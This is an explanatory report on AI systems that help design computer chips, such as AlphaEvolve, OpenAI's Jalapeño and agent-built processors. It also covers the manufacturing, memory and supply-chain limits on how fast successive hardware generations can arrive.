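Jones and colleagues also predicted that even a poor replicator would improve by Darwinian selection once it was "out in the world". Printers did improve, but buyers favoured those that were cheap to mass-produce, whether or not they copied themselves well. Ecological selection would need offspring that can also reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether their robots' offspring can make a third robot.

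## AI systems that design the chips they run on

Although chips are among the hardest parts for a self-copying machine to make, their design is among the easiest to automate. Engineers write most of a digital chip as code and test it in software long before a factory makes the chip. An evolutionary search can therefore score a new circuit without building it, and a language model can edit the circuit's code as it would any other program.

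### The stages of chip design

| Stage | Result | How a program can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document that states what the chip must do, and how fast, small and efficient it should be | It can't, because the specification is the standard for scoring everything else |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Code that specifies what the circuit does at each clock step | A simulator runs the code and counts the clock steps that each task takes |
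| Verification | Evidence that the code does what the specification requires | Tests compare the circuit's outputs with those of a trusted model |
| Layout | A map of every logic gate and wire | Design tools calculate the area, power and highest clock rate, and count violations of the factory's rules |
| Tape-out | Release of the finished layout to the factory | Final checks confirm that the layout matches the circuit, but people decide whether to release it |

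A leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18–36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because a faulty circuit can't be corrected after it is manufactured.

A search program can combine the measurements in the table into a single fitness score. For example, it might reject any circuit that fails a test and rank the rest by speed per watt. Correctness is the hardest to measure. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. So engineers test a sample, or use formal verification, in which a program proves that two circuits always give the same output. A search that relies on a sample may keep a circuit that is smaller only because it gives wrong answers to inputs outside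 the sample.

The reality gap is narrower for digital chips than for robots. Factories supply measured models of their standard logic gates, and the usual design rules exclude the stray electrical effects that Thompson's evolved circuit depended on.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPU

AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary search to computer code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person has to supply instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is the program that calculates the fitness score.

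1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose edits. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator compiles and runs each new program, checks that it is correct and scores it.
4. The best of the correct programs go into the database, where they can become parents in later rounds.

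*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the language model's edits mutations. As in other evolutionary searches, the database could fill with near-copies of one good program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can keep separate populations, or keep the best program in each of many categories, such as short and long programs.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had changed one circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for AI work. The circuit is used for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. Engineers had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve rewrote its code to remove unnecessary bits. The new version passed tests of its correctness, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU.

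A circuit can have more bits than it needs. Suppose it adds up 256 products of two 8-bit numbers. The total can't exceed 16,646,400, which fits in 24 bits. If the designer had given the adder 32 bits, removing eight would make it about a quarter smaller without changing any result. Design software often finds such savings by itself. According to Google's technical paper on AlphaEvolve, tools used later in the design process independently caught the saving in the TPU circuit. AlphaEvolve's edit may therefore have made little difference to the finished chip.

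By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. The announcement does not give the number of circuits AlphaEvolve has changed or the area or power saved.

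Even a large improvement to one component may have a small effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve made one matrix routine in Gemini's software 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time. The same arithmetic applies to a circuit that occupies a small part of a chip.

The TPU work is still the closest deployed case of evolutionary search improving an AI's own hardware, since Gemini models both propose the circuits and run on TPUs. It is a form of breeding, because people choose which circuit to work on, supply the evaluator and decide whether the winner goes into the chip. The competing circuits exist only as code in a database.

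### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models. The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical account. The models redesigned adders, multipliers and circuits that convert between number formats. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes shrank the logic gates in the chip's vector unit by about 13% and in its matrix unit by about 10%, and tests on finished chips confirmed the improvements. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also gives 10% for the matrix unit but 8% for the vector unit, possibly because the two vector figures cover different parts of the unit.

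OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia systems on three publicly available language models. It reports peak throughput in tokens (short pieces of text) per second per kilowatt of the chips' rated power.

| Language model | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
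| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests didn't include long conversations with many turns. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, and they calculate that Jalapeño still produces more text per megawatt.

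AI-designed circuits probably account for only a small part of this lead, because making two units about a tenth smaller can't by itself raise efficiency by 50–90%. OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, and its engineers led that work.

The effect on speed of development is harder to judge. OpenAI says that AI let the team go from initial design to tape-out in nine months, by exploring alternatives and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, and say that design work began in mid-2024. Both figures are shorter than the usual 18–36 months, but nobody designed the same chip without AI, so the time the models saved is unknown. Shan and colleagues also credit a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

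Other companies did much of the remaining work. OpenAI (2026) says Broadcom contributed networking technology and the silicon implementation, which turns a design into a physical chip. Celestica provided expertise in circuit boards and racks. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the main die. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, though Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

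In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had also used the method to rewrite the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. According to 凤凰网, the best results improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by 14%, and AMD included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture. This is better evidence of design ability than the savings on Jalapeño, because AMD's blocks were already highly optimised, while Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip of its kind.

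OpenAI's method may not be evolutionary search in the strict sense. The company's August account of Jalapeño describes trying and measuring alternatives, but not storing a population of designs and deriving new ones from the best.

### Agents that produce whole designs

Google's and OpenAI's models improved parts of chips that people had designed. Some developers have gone further by giving the whole design to AI agents, models that use software tools over many steps. Krishna and colleagues at the startup Verkor built two versions of an agent system called Design Conductor. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system from China. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, has announced two chips, Redwood and Frostbite.

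| System | What people specified | Time | Current form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | A processor's instruction set, basic structure and performance targets, in 219 words | 12 hours | Layout |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | An algorithm to put into hardware, a target chip, a clock rate and number formats | 80 hours | Layout for a reprogrammable chip |
| ChipOmni | A small computer system on a chip, in plain language | 16 sessions | Layout |
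| Redwood | The architecture of an AI chip, written by two people | Under two weeks | Running on a reprogrammable chip |
| Frostbite | 25 programs that the chip should run well | Not stated | Layout |

None of these designs has been made as a custom chip. A layout shows that a design meets the rules and timing limits in the tools' models. Running the design on a reprogrammable chip is stronger evidence because it uses real circuits. But a reprogrammable chip is much slower than a custom chip, and it can't show how much power the custom chip would use.

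Design Conductor was asked to build a processor for RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then wrote the RTL one module at a time, with tests for each module. It then ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with Spike, a RISC-V simulator written by people. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still executed an instruction it should have skipped. The agent traced the resulting wrong value back through the recorded signals and identified the faulty logic.

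Finally, the agent turned several versions of the processor into complete layouts and compared their timing. The result ran at 1.48 GHz, just short of the 1.6 GHz target, and was about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so it would need more work before a factory could make it.

The 219 words had to be very precise. For example, they limited the processor to an average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and Krishna and colleagues found that without that line the agent sometimes produced a much slower design. The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid, such as expecting fewer lines of code to give a faster circuit. Reports from the design tools corrected it, so these automatic scores made up for some of its poor judgement.

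Some people in the industry objected that the models might have learned from existing RISC-V designs in their training data. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reject this objection in *Design Conductor 2.0*, and their second system tests it better. They asked the system for a chip that implements TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the memory a language model uses while it writes. They knew of no earlier hardware for this method. The system designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to a reprogrammable chip at 125 MHz. The published tests ran in simulation, with a context of only 64 tokens because simulation servers were limited. The area for a custom version, 5.7 square millimetres, is an estimate.

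ChipOmni completed a longer sequence of stages, starting with a minimal RISC-V processor, extending it, and then adding memory and connections for other devices. Over 16 sessions, it resolved 12 recorded problems, and it reduced wire-routing rule violations from 82,385 to zero in seven rounds. The layout, which has a target clock rate of only 25 MHz, passed the final physical checks without human help after the start.

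Wang and colleagues also tested how well ChipOmni could write checks that reveal faulty circuits. Across 83 existing designs, its checks caught 18.3% of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 10.2% for the underlying language model alone. An agent that wrote both the circuit and all the checks could therefore approve a faulty design. Design Conductor avoided part of this problem because Spike provided an independent standard, but a new kind of chip may have no such standard.

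Redwood, announced in August 2026, is an AI chip for robots, drones and similar devices. AI designed it, and a prototype on a reprogrammable chip already runs language models at 250 MHz. Architect Labs says Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that this compares a measured Nvidia chip with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it.

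### Frostbite's new architecture

Frostbite, announced in November 2026, gave its agents the most freedom because they designed the instruction set as well as the circuit, although people had already chosen what the processor should do well. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the agents could tune the design on ten of the 25 programs, and the company kept the other 15 for the final evaluation.

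The agents read research papers, built simple models of possible processors and settled on interaction nets. An interaction net represents a program as a network of connected nodes and runs it by rewriting pairs of nodes. Pairs ready for rewriting never overlap, so the processor can rewrite many at once without affecting the result. One example program, which places five queens on a five-by-five chessboard, needs 3,183 rewrites. The longest chain that must happen in order is 262 rewrites, so on average about 12 can happen at once.

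TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes a CPU designed by AI agents. The team deleted the agents' first design document, which was 141 pages long, after the first RTL code showed that many of its estimates were badly wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. In the finished design, idle sections take work from busy neighbouring sections and switch off when there is none to take, a feature that nobody requested.

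| Test programs | Performance per watt, compared with a conventional core |
|---|---|
| The 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| The 15 kept for evaluation | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The company's headline figure is 4.59, but the best estimate for new programs is 3.83. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) also emphasises the lower figure. The difference suggests that the search partly fitted the chip to its test programs, though the evaluation programs may also suit interaction nets less well.

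The core Frostbite was compared with is modest. Architect Labs calls it a modern "superscalar" core, meaning that it can start several instructions at once. TechSpot describes it as a simple core that runs instructions in order, like those that phones use for light background tasks. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither is evidence that Frostbite would beat the most efficient high-performance processors by the same margin. All of Frostbite's power figures come from models, and it can't run existing software.

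### Tests that are too short

Longer test runs can also change which design performs best. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes agents at the University of Tokyo that developed a simple processor into a much more advanced one. A human set goals, suggested directions and approved the work, while the agents wrote and tested the register-transfer level (RTL) code. Each candidate design had a record of its parent, similar to a lineage in evolutionary search. On a physical reprogrammable chip (FPGA), the final processor completed about 21 times as many rounds of a standard benchmark per second as the first.

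The agents added a new method for predicting which instructions the processor would need next. It saved time in a test of ten rounds but made the processor about 10% slower over 8,000 rounds. The slowdown began at round 238, when another part of the processor got stuck in a state that made it wait unnecessarily. A search that relied on the short test would have kept the slower design.

The full test took almost four hours in simulation but about 25 minutes on the reprogrammable chip, including the time to load the new design. Faster hardware can improve selection as well as save time, because it makes longer tests practical. The benefit would be greater for a large AI chip, which takes far longer to simulate.

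### AlphaChip and its critics

The longest dispute over how to judge AI-designed chips concerns AlphaChip, an earlier Google system that handles one part of the layout stage, arranging a chip's large blocks, mainly memories. A team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie introduced the method in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Nature, 2021).

AlphaChip places a chip's blocks on a grid one at a time. A program then scores the finished layout by the estimated length of the wires, how crowded they are and how densely the components are packed. The system adjusts a neural network so that placements leading to good scores become more likely. This is reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search, because there is no population of competing layouts. "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" (2021) reported that the method took under six hours to produce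 layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has used it to design its AI chips, called TPUs.

Critics argued that the paper had not compared AlphaChip with strong enough alternatives. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did as well as AlphaChip or better. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial design tool, which could have given AlphaChip an advantage.

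Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other designs before it starts a new one. They said the team had also used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the method on older manufacturing processes. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, so outsiders could not easily have run the comparison it wanted.

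Both sides could be partly right. AlphaChip may work well for Google, which can train it on many private TPU designs, but give other companies little advantage over existing tools. Its use in several generations of TPU shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than the best alternative. Outsiders cannot make that comparison directly because Google has not published the TPU blocks they would need.

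### How much of the loop is closed

Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, whose stated aim is "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it". In this loop, AI models would design better chips, and better models trained on those chips would design the next ones. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company developed for $32 million. A variant of the model powers the company's chip-design platform. The public results so far cover only half of the loop, since Ricursive designed the model to run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips.

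| Step in the loop | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|
| Proposing a change to a circuit | AI models, including for chips that companies have manufactured |
| Checking and scoring the change | Programs, mostly with standards and test cases that people chose |
| Choosing between candidates | Programs during a search, but people decide what goes into a commercial chip |
| Writing the specification | People |
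| Approving tape-out | People |
| Making the chip | A conventional factory |

The loop from RTL to layout can therefore run without people, at least for small chips. The agents still need a goal, and defining one can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Those experts were working on problems in mathematics and science, where a good answer is often easier to define than a good commercial chip.

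People may keep this role because AI systems lack the necessary judgement, or because people should be responsible for the result. Krishna and colleagues wrote in their first paper that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems. Their second system needed less guidance only a few months later, so the need for human judgement may shrink as models improve. *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a book chapter from Harvard, argues from responsibility that human architects keep the authority to reject AI-generated designs and remain answerable for the decision to deploy them. Better models would not remove that reason for human control, although a company could still choose to give up that control.

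Even a fully automated design process would improve custom chips only as fast as factories could make them. Jalapeño's first tape-out was in November 2025, and a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was still in the factory in August 2026. By contrast, Architect Labs says it can usually regenerate, check and reload Redwood within 48 hours of a change to its specification, because a reprogrammable chip needs no new manufacturing.

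## From a finished design to working hardware

After tape-out, the first samples of an advanced AI chip take about six months to arrive, and working servers take several months more. OpenAI says it designed its Jalapeño chip in nine months, and the chip taped out in November 2025. Shan and colleagues report that by late August 2026, engineers had spent only about three months running software on the actual chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expected a limited number of working systems by the end of 2026, 13 months after tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin chip taped out a month before Jalapeño and started to reach customers about ten months later.

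### Masks and wafers

The factory first needs a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. A set costs the same whether the factory makes ten chips or a million, so testing 100 designs, each with its own set, would cost more than $3 billion in masks. Several small test designs can share one set, which reduces the cost of each but not the waiting time.

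The factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto it, and then remove, add or alter material in the places the pattern exposes. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the total at thousands of steps over three to four months. Newer processes tend to need more of the difficult steps. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's first 3-nanometre process used extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most demanding kind, for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as its 5-nanometre process.

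The first version of a chip rarely goes into mass production. Wong and colleagues say that most designs need several revisions, each of which requires new masks and adds months to the schedule.

### Packaging, testing and installation

An AI chip also needs fast memory beside it. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking 12 to 16 layers of memory chips, as Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* describes. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a base that carries the wires between them.

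One bad component or joint can ruin the whole package. Suppose a package has one processor and eight memory stacks, and each of the nine has a 99% chance of working after assembly. The chance that all of them work is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. TSMC must keep this yield above 90% to avoid financial losses, according to Jun He, a vice president at the company quoted in a Taipei Times report posted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

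Engineers then test the packages on custom boards, look for design errors and sort the chips by performance. They also run some under stress to find those likely to fail early. Chips that pass go into servers, which need their own tests and software. TSMC now aims to raise production of a new AI chip from zero to its peak in nine months. The chips must then be installed, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes that they enter service four months after their sale.

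### Hardware generations per decade

A new generation can build fully on the last one only after engineers have tested the real chips. At Jalapeño's pace, that means nine months of design, six months of waiting for chips and three months of testing, or 18 months in all. Ten years would then allow

120 months / 18 months ≈ 6.7 generations.

The result depends on how long the design takes and how much evidence the designers wait for.

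| Case | Design (months) | Tape-out to results (months) | Generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project, at the midpoint of 18–36 months | 27 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Jalapeño, counting from the first hiring | 16 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Jalapeño, by OpenAI's count | 9 | 9 | 6.7 |
| The same, waiting for the first working systems | 9 | 13 | 5.5 |
| The same, waiting for most of the production | 9 | 25 | 3.5 |
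| Instant design | 0 | 9 | 13.3 |

Even an AI that could design a chip instantly would complete only about 13 generations in a decade unless manufacturing and testing also became faster.

Companies release chips more often than this by overlapping the generations. Jun He says customers now upgrade their AI chips nearly every year, instead of every two or three years. In August 2026, OpenAI was well into developing its second chip but had not yet put the first into service. But if a company started a new design every 12 months and each took 18 months to design, make and test, the second design would start six months before the first chip's results were complete. The second could use early findings, but only the third could build on the full results from the start. Overlap would give the company ten chips in a decade, but a series in which each design started with the full results of the one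 before would gain a chip only every two years.

Software trials are far faster. The University of Tokyo's processor took about 25 minutes to load and test on a reprogrammable chip. At that rate, 100 such chips could run 5,760 tests a day, or about 3 million in 18 months.

Even a few hardware generations can produce large gains, because each tape-out incorporates the results of all the design search before it. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin system delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor. That gain came in one product generation, though better memory and software contributed to it along with the processor.

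The manufacturing process changes more slowly. TSMC has typically introduced a major new process every two years. By September 2022, the first customers for Intel's 18A process had an early design kit, the files that describe what the factory can make. Wong and colleagues date the first Intel processors made with 18A to January 2026, more than three years later.

### Testing between tape-outs

Chip companies test designs before manufacture on emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that behave like the planned chip. Wong and colleagues say emulators run at about 50 MHz, around 1,000 times faster than software simulation. A finished chip running at 1.5 GHz would be another 30 times faster. One minute of its work would take half an hour on the emulator and about three weeks in simulation. Emulators are fast enough for engineers to start an operating system and debug its software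 months before the chip exists.

Other programs predict a chip's performance without reproducing every signal. OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño predicts performance to within 5% of what is measured on the hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. That is accurate enough to reject a design that is 20% slower than another, but not always to rank two designs that differ by 2%.

Testing candidates on reprogrammable chips can also lead to the wrong design for a custom chip. Krishna and colleagues asked their AI agent for the fastest possible encryption circuit, first on a reprogrammable chip and then as a layout for a custom chip, and the agent chose quite different structures. The reprogrammable version used that chip's built-in lookup tables and ran at 1 GHz. The custom version split part of the calculation into many tiny stages, which raised its clock rate to 3.2 GHz in the design tools' model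 but would have worked poorly on the reprogrammable chip. A search that scored every candidate on reprogrammable chips would probably have discarded the better custom design.

Neither method fully captures manufacturing. Transistors come out slightly faster or slower than intended, and their behaviour changes with voltage and temperature. Design tools check the extremes, such as a supply voltage 10% too low, but they rely on the factory's models. For a new process, those models are at first based entirely on simulation and improve only as the factory measures test chips. Tests on an emulator also miss packaging defects and faults that take months to develop.

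### Lithography machines and new factories

A chip factory depends on other factories that are just as specialised. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. This turns the tin into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then the wafer. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. Both are German companies.

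This chain is a practical example of the closure problem in NASA's lunar factory. A lithography machine contains about 100,000 parts, including chips. If an AI designed a better machine, people would still have to make its mirrors, lasers and control electronics, or first build factories that could make them.

New chip plants also take years. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* gives a rule of thumb of three months to make a chip, three years to design one and five years to take a factory from concept to volume production. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a new memory plant at $15–20 billion. Anyone estimating how fast an automated economy could grow has to allow for these delays or explain how machines would avoid them.

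### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory makers already know how to design their products, but they can't make enough to meet demand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers. CSIS reports a projection that data centres will use about 70% of all memory output in 2026. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because it takes roughly three times as much production capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. In November 2026, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said customers were getting about half the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*.

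Higher spending has not quickly relieved the memory shortage. Micron is spending $50 billion on an expansion in Boise, Idaho, where Supply Chain Connect says the first new factory should produce its first wafers in mid-2027. The company plans to move equipment into its new Hiroshima factory only in the second half of 2028. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that new plants make a meaningful difference only a few quarters after their first output. Micron had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 production. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that those two companies also expect shortages to last for years despite higher investment, partly because manufacturing has become more complex.

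Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. In July, investors were already worrying about oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). By November, the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group thought supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory companies benefit from sounding pessimistic, because customers who fear a shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. The shortage is also partly a result of the companies' investment cuts during the 2023 slump, so its length doesn't show how quickly new capacity could be built. Still, even companies with working designs, experienced staff and tens of billions of dollars need years to add capacity.

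### China's compute gap

China has skilled chip designers, abundant electricity and a government willing to spend heavily on the industry, but it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and sales records to estimate which chips were inside.

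Horinger had about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips in operation, plus some older chips. Together they matched roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3–12% of Colossus 2.

The gap is wider in total production than at these two sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip also has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing capacity is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

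Memory limits Huawei as well. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. This suggests that a determined industry can close part of such a gap within a few years, even while far behind in lithography.

Export controls caused much of this gap, so it is better evidence of what happens when one part of the supply chain is missing than of how fast China could expand with free access to equipment. An AI system that tried to build its own chip industry would start with many more parts missing.

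### Parts for robots

Robots need less extreme manufacturing than advanced chips, but several of their parts come from only a few countries or companies.

| Part | Purpose | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints | Many countries make them, but compact, powerful ones usually need rare-earth magnets |
| Rare-earth magnets | Give a small motor a strong magnetic field | China makes about 90% |
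| Precision gears | Turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement | Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco are leading suppliers, with growing Chinese competition |
| Sensors | Measure joint angles, forces and surroundings | More widely spread, though Sony leads in camera chips |
| Batteries | Supply power away from a socket | China makes more than three-quarters of lithium-ion cells |

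Magnets are probably the most exposed of these. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories in other countries paused production within two months. Elon Musk said the restrictions had also affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

These shortages limit the number of robots more than the speed of their evolution. A workshop can print a new skeleton in hours and reuse the same motors, as the Autonomous Robot Evolution project did. But a million humanoids with 30 powered joints each would need about 30 million motors and a similar number of gears or screw mechanisms. A design that needs a new type of motor or gear has to wait for new tooling and tests.

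### How AI could shorten the process

The best-measured example of AI speeding up work after tape-out is the software for Jalapeño. A new chip needs many small, highly optimised programs called kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices. OpenAI's engineers at first worked closely with its Codex coding system on these, but an improved version later wrote working kernels on its own. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in less than two weeks. The team also went from running a model across eight chips to 32 in eight days. This helps engineers test real chips and improve their performance faster, but it doesn't make the chips arrive sooner.

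Manufacturing could also become much faster. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, aims to cut the production time for 2-nanometre chips from a typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). The company plans to process every wafer individually, whereas conventional factories handle some steps in batches. If a wafer goes through 2,000 steps, each takes an average of 86 minutes in a 120-day cycle and 11 minutes in a 15-day cycle, including waiting for a machine. If Rapidus succeeds, it will show that most of the usual production time is avoidable. However, these are targets for a factory due to begin mass production in 2027, and it is easier to rush a few urgent wafers than all of them.

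TSMC has already achieved smaller savings. Jun He's schedule for reaching peak production is three quarters, 30% shorter than before, and he stresses close work with local equipment suppliers. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that the company planned to start increasing production at five 2-nanometre plants in 2026, and that its 2-nanometre yields were improving faster than those of the previous process. Working on five plants at once adds capacity sooner but does not make any one plant quicker to build. AI could help by finding the causes of defects or planning construction, but the evidence that it saves time on a whole factory is much weaker than the evidence from chip software.

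Design is likely to keep getting faster. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026) thinks chip development could fall to a third of its current length because teams now often fix design problems in days rather than weeks. Chen bases this opinion on project reviews, not industry-wide measurements. Another SemiWiki article describes how the chip company Socionext used AI-assisted tools to reach several tape-outs of stacked chips in quick succession, but calls high-yield mass production "the next big hurdle".

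Some of the time AI saves may also go into designing more complicated chips. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by 20%. At those rates, the work needed for each new chip doubles about every three years. AI would have to offset that growth before projects became any shorter.

Suppose designers cut Jalapeño's nine-month design cycle to three months, and the factory cut wafer processing from 120 days to 50. With packaging and testing unchanged, a generation would take about 9.7 months, and about 12 generations would fit in ten years instead of 6.7. Processing wafers in 15 days would raise the number to 14. Packaging and testing would then take up most of each generation's time.

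Simpler designs could avoid some of the delay, but with lower performance. An older manufacturing process needs fewer difficult layers and cheaper masks, but its chips do less work for their size and power. A reprogrammable chip, such as the one that runs Redwood, avoids new masks altogether. The encryption circuits that Krishna and colleagues describe give a rough idea of the lost speed. The reprogrammable version handled just over 100 gigabits per second, compared with more than 400 in the model of the custom chip.

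## What robots do in the factories that make robots

Building hardware without people would require machines that can do physical work, but AI systems have made more measurable progress on computer work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

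Physical work has no equally good measure. One of the few published success rates comes from XPeng, a Chinese carmaker developing a humanoid robot called IRON. Citing analysts' notes, 中财网's *小鹏IRON量产提速 物理AI临界点将至* (2026) reports that the program controlling IRON's hands succeeds at 55% of its tasks after training on 10,000 hours of data. The report does not name the tasks or compare the results with a person's, so the figure doesn't show that robots are ahead, even though it is higher than 41.3%.

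How much a failure matters depends on whether the robot can try again. Suppose a job has 20 steps and every step must succeed.

| Success rate per attempt | Job completed with one try per step | Job completed with up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Under 0.001% | 15% |
| 90% | 12% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the robot detects every failure and that no failure breaks anything. Both are often true when a robot picks up a box, but often false when it pushes in a fragile connector.

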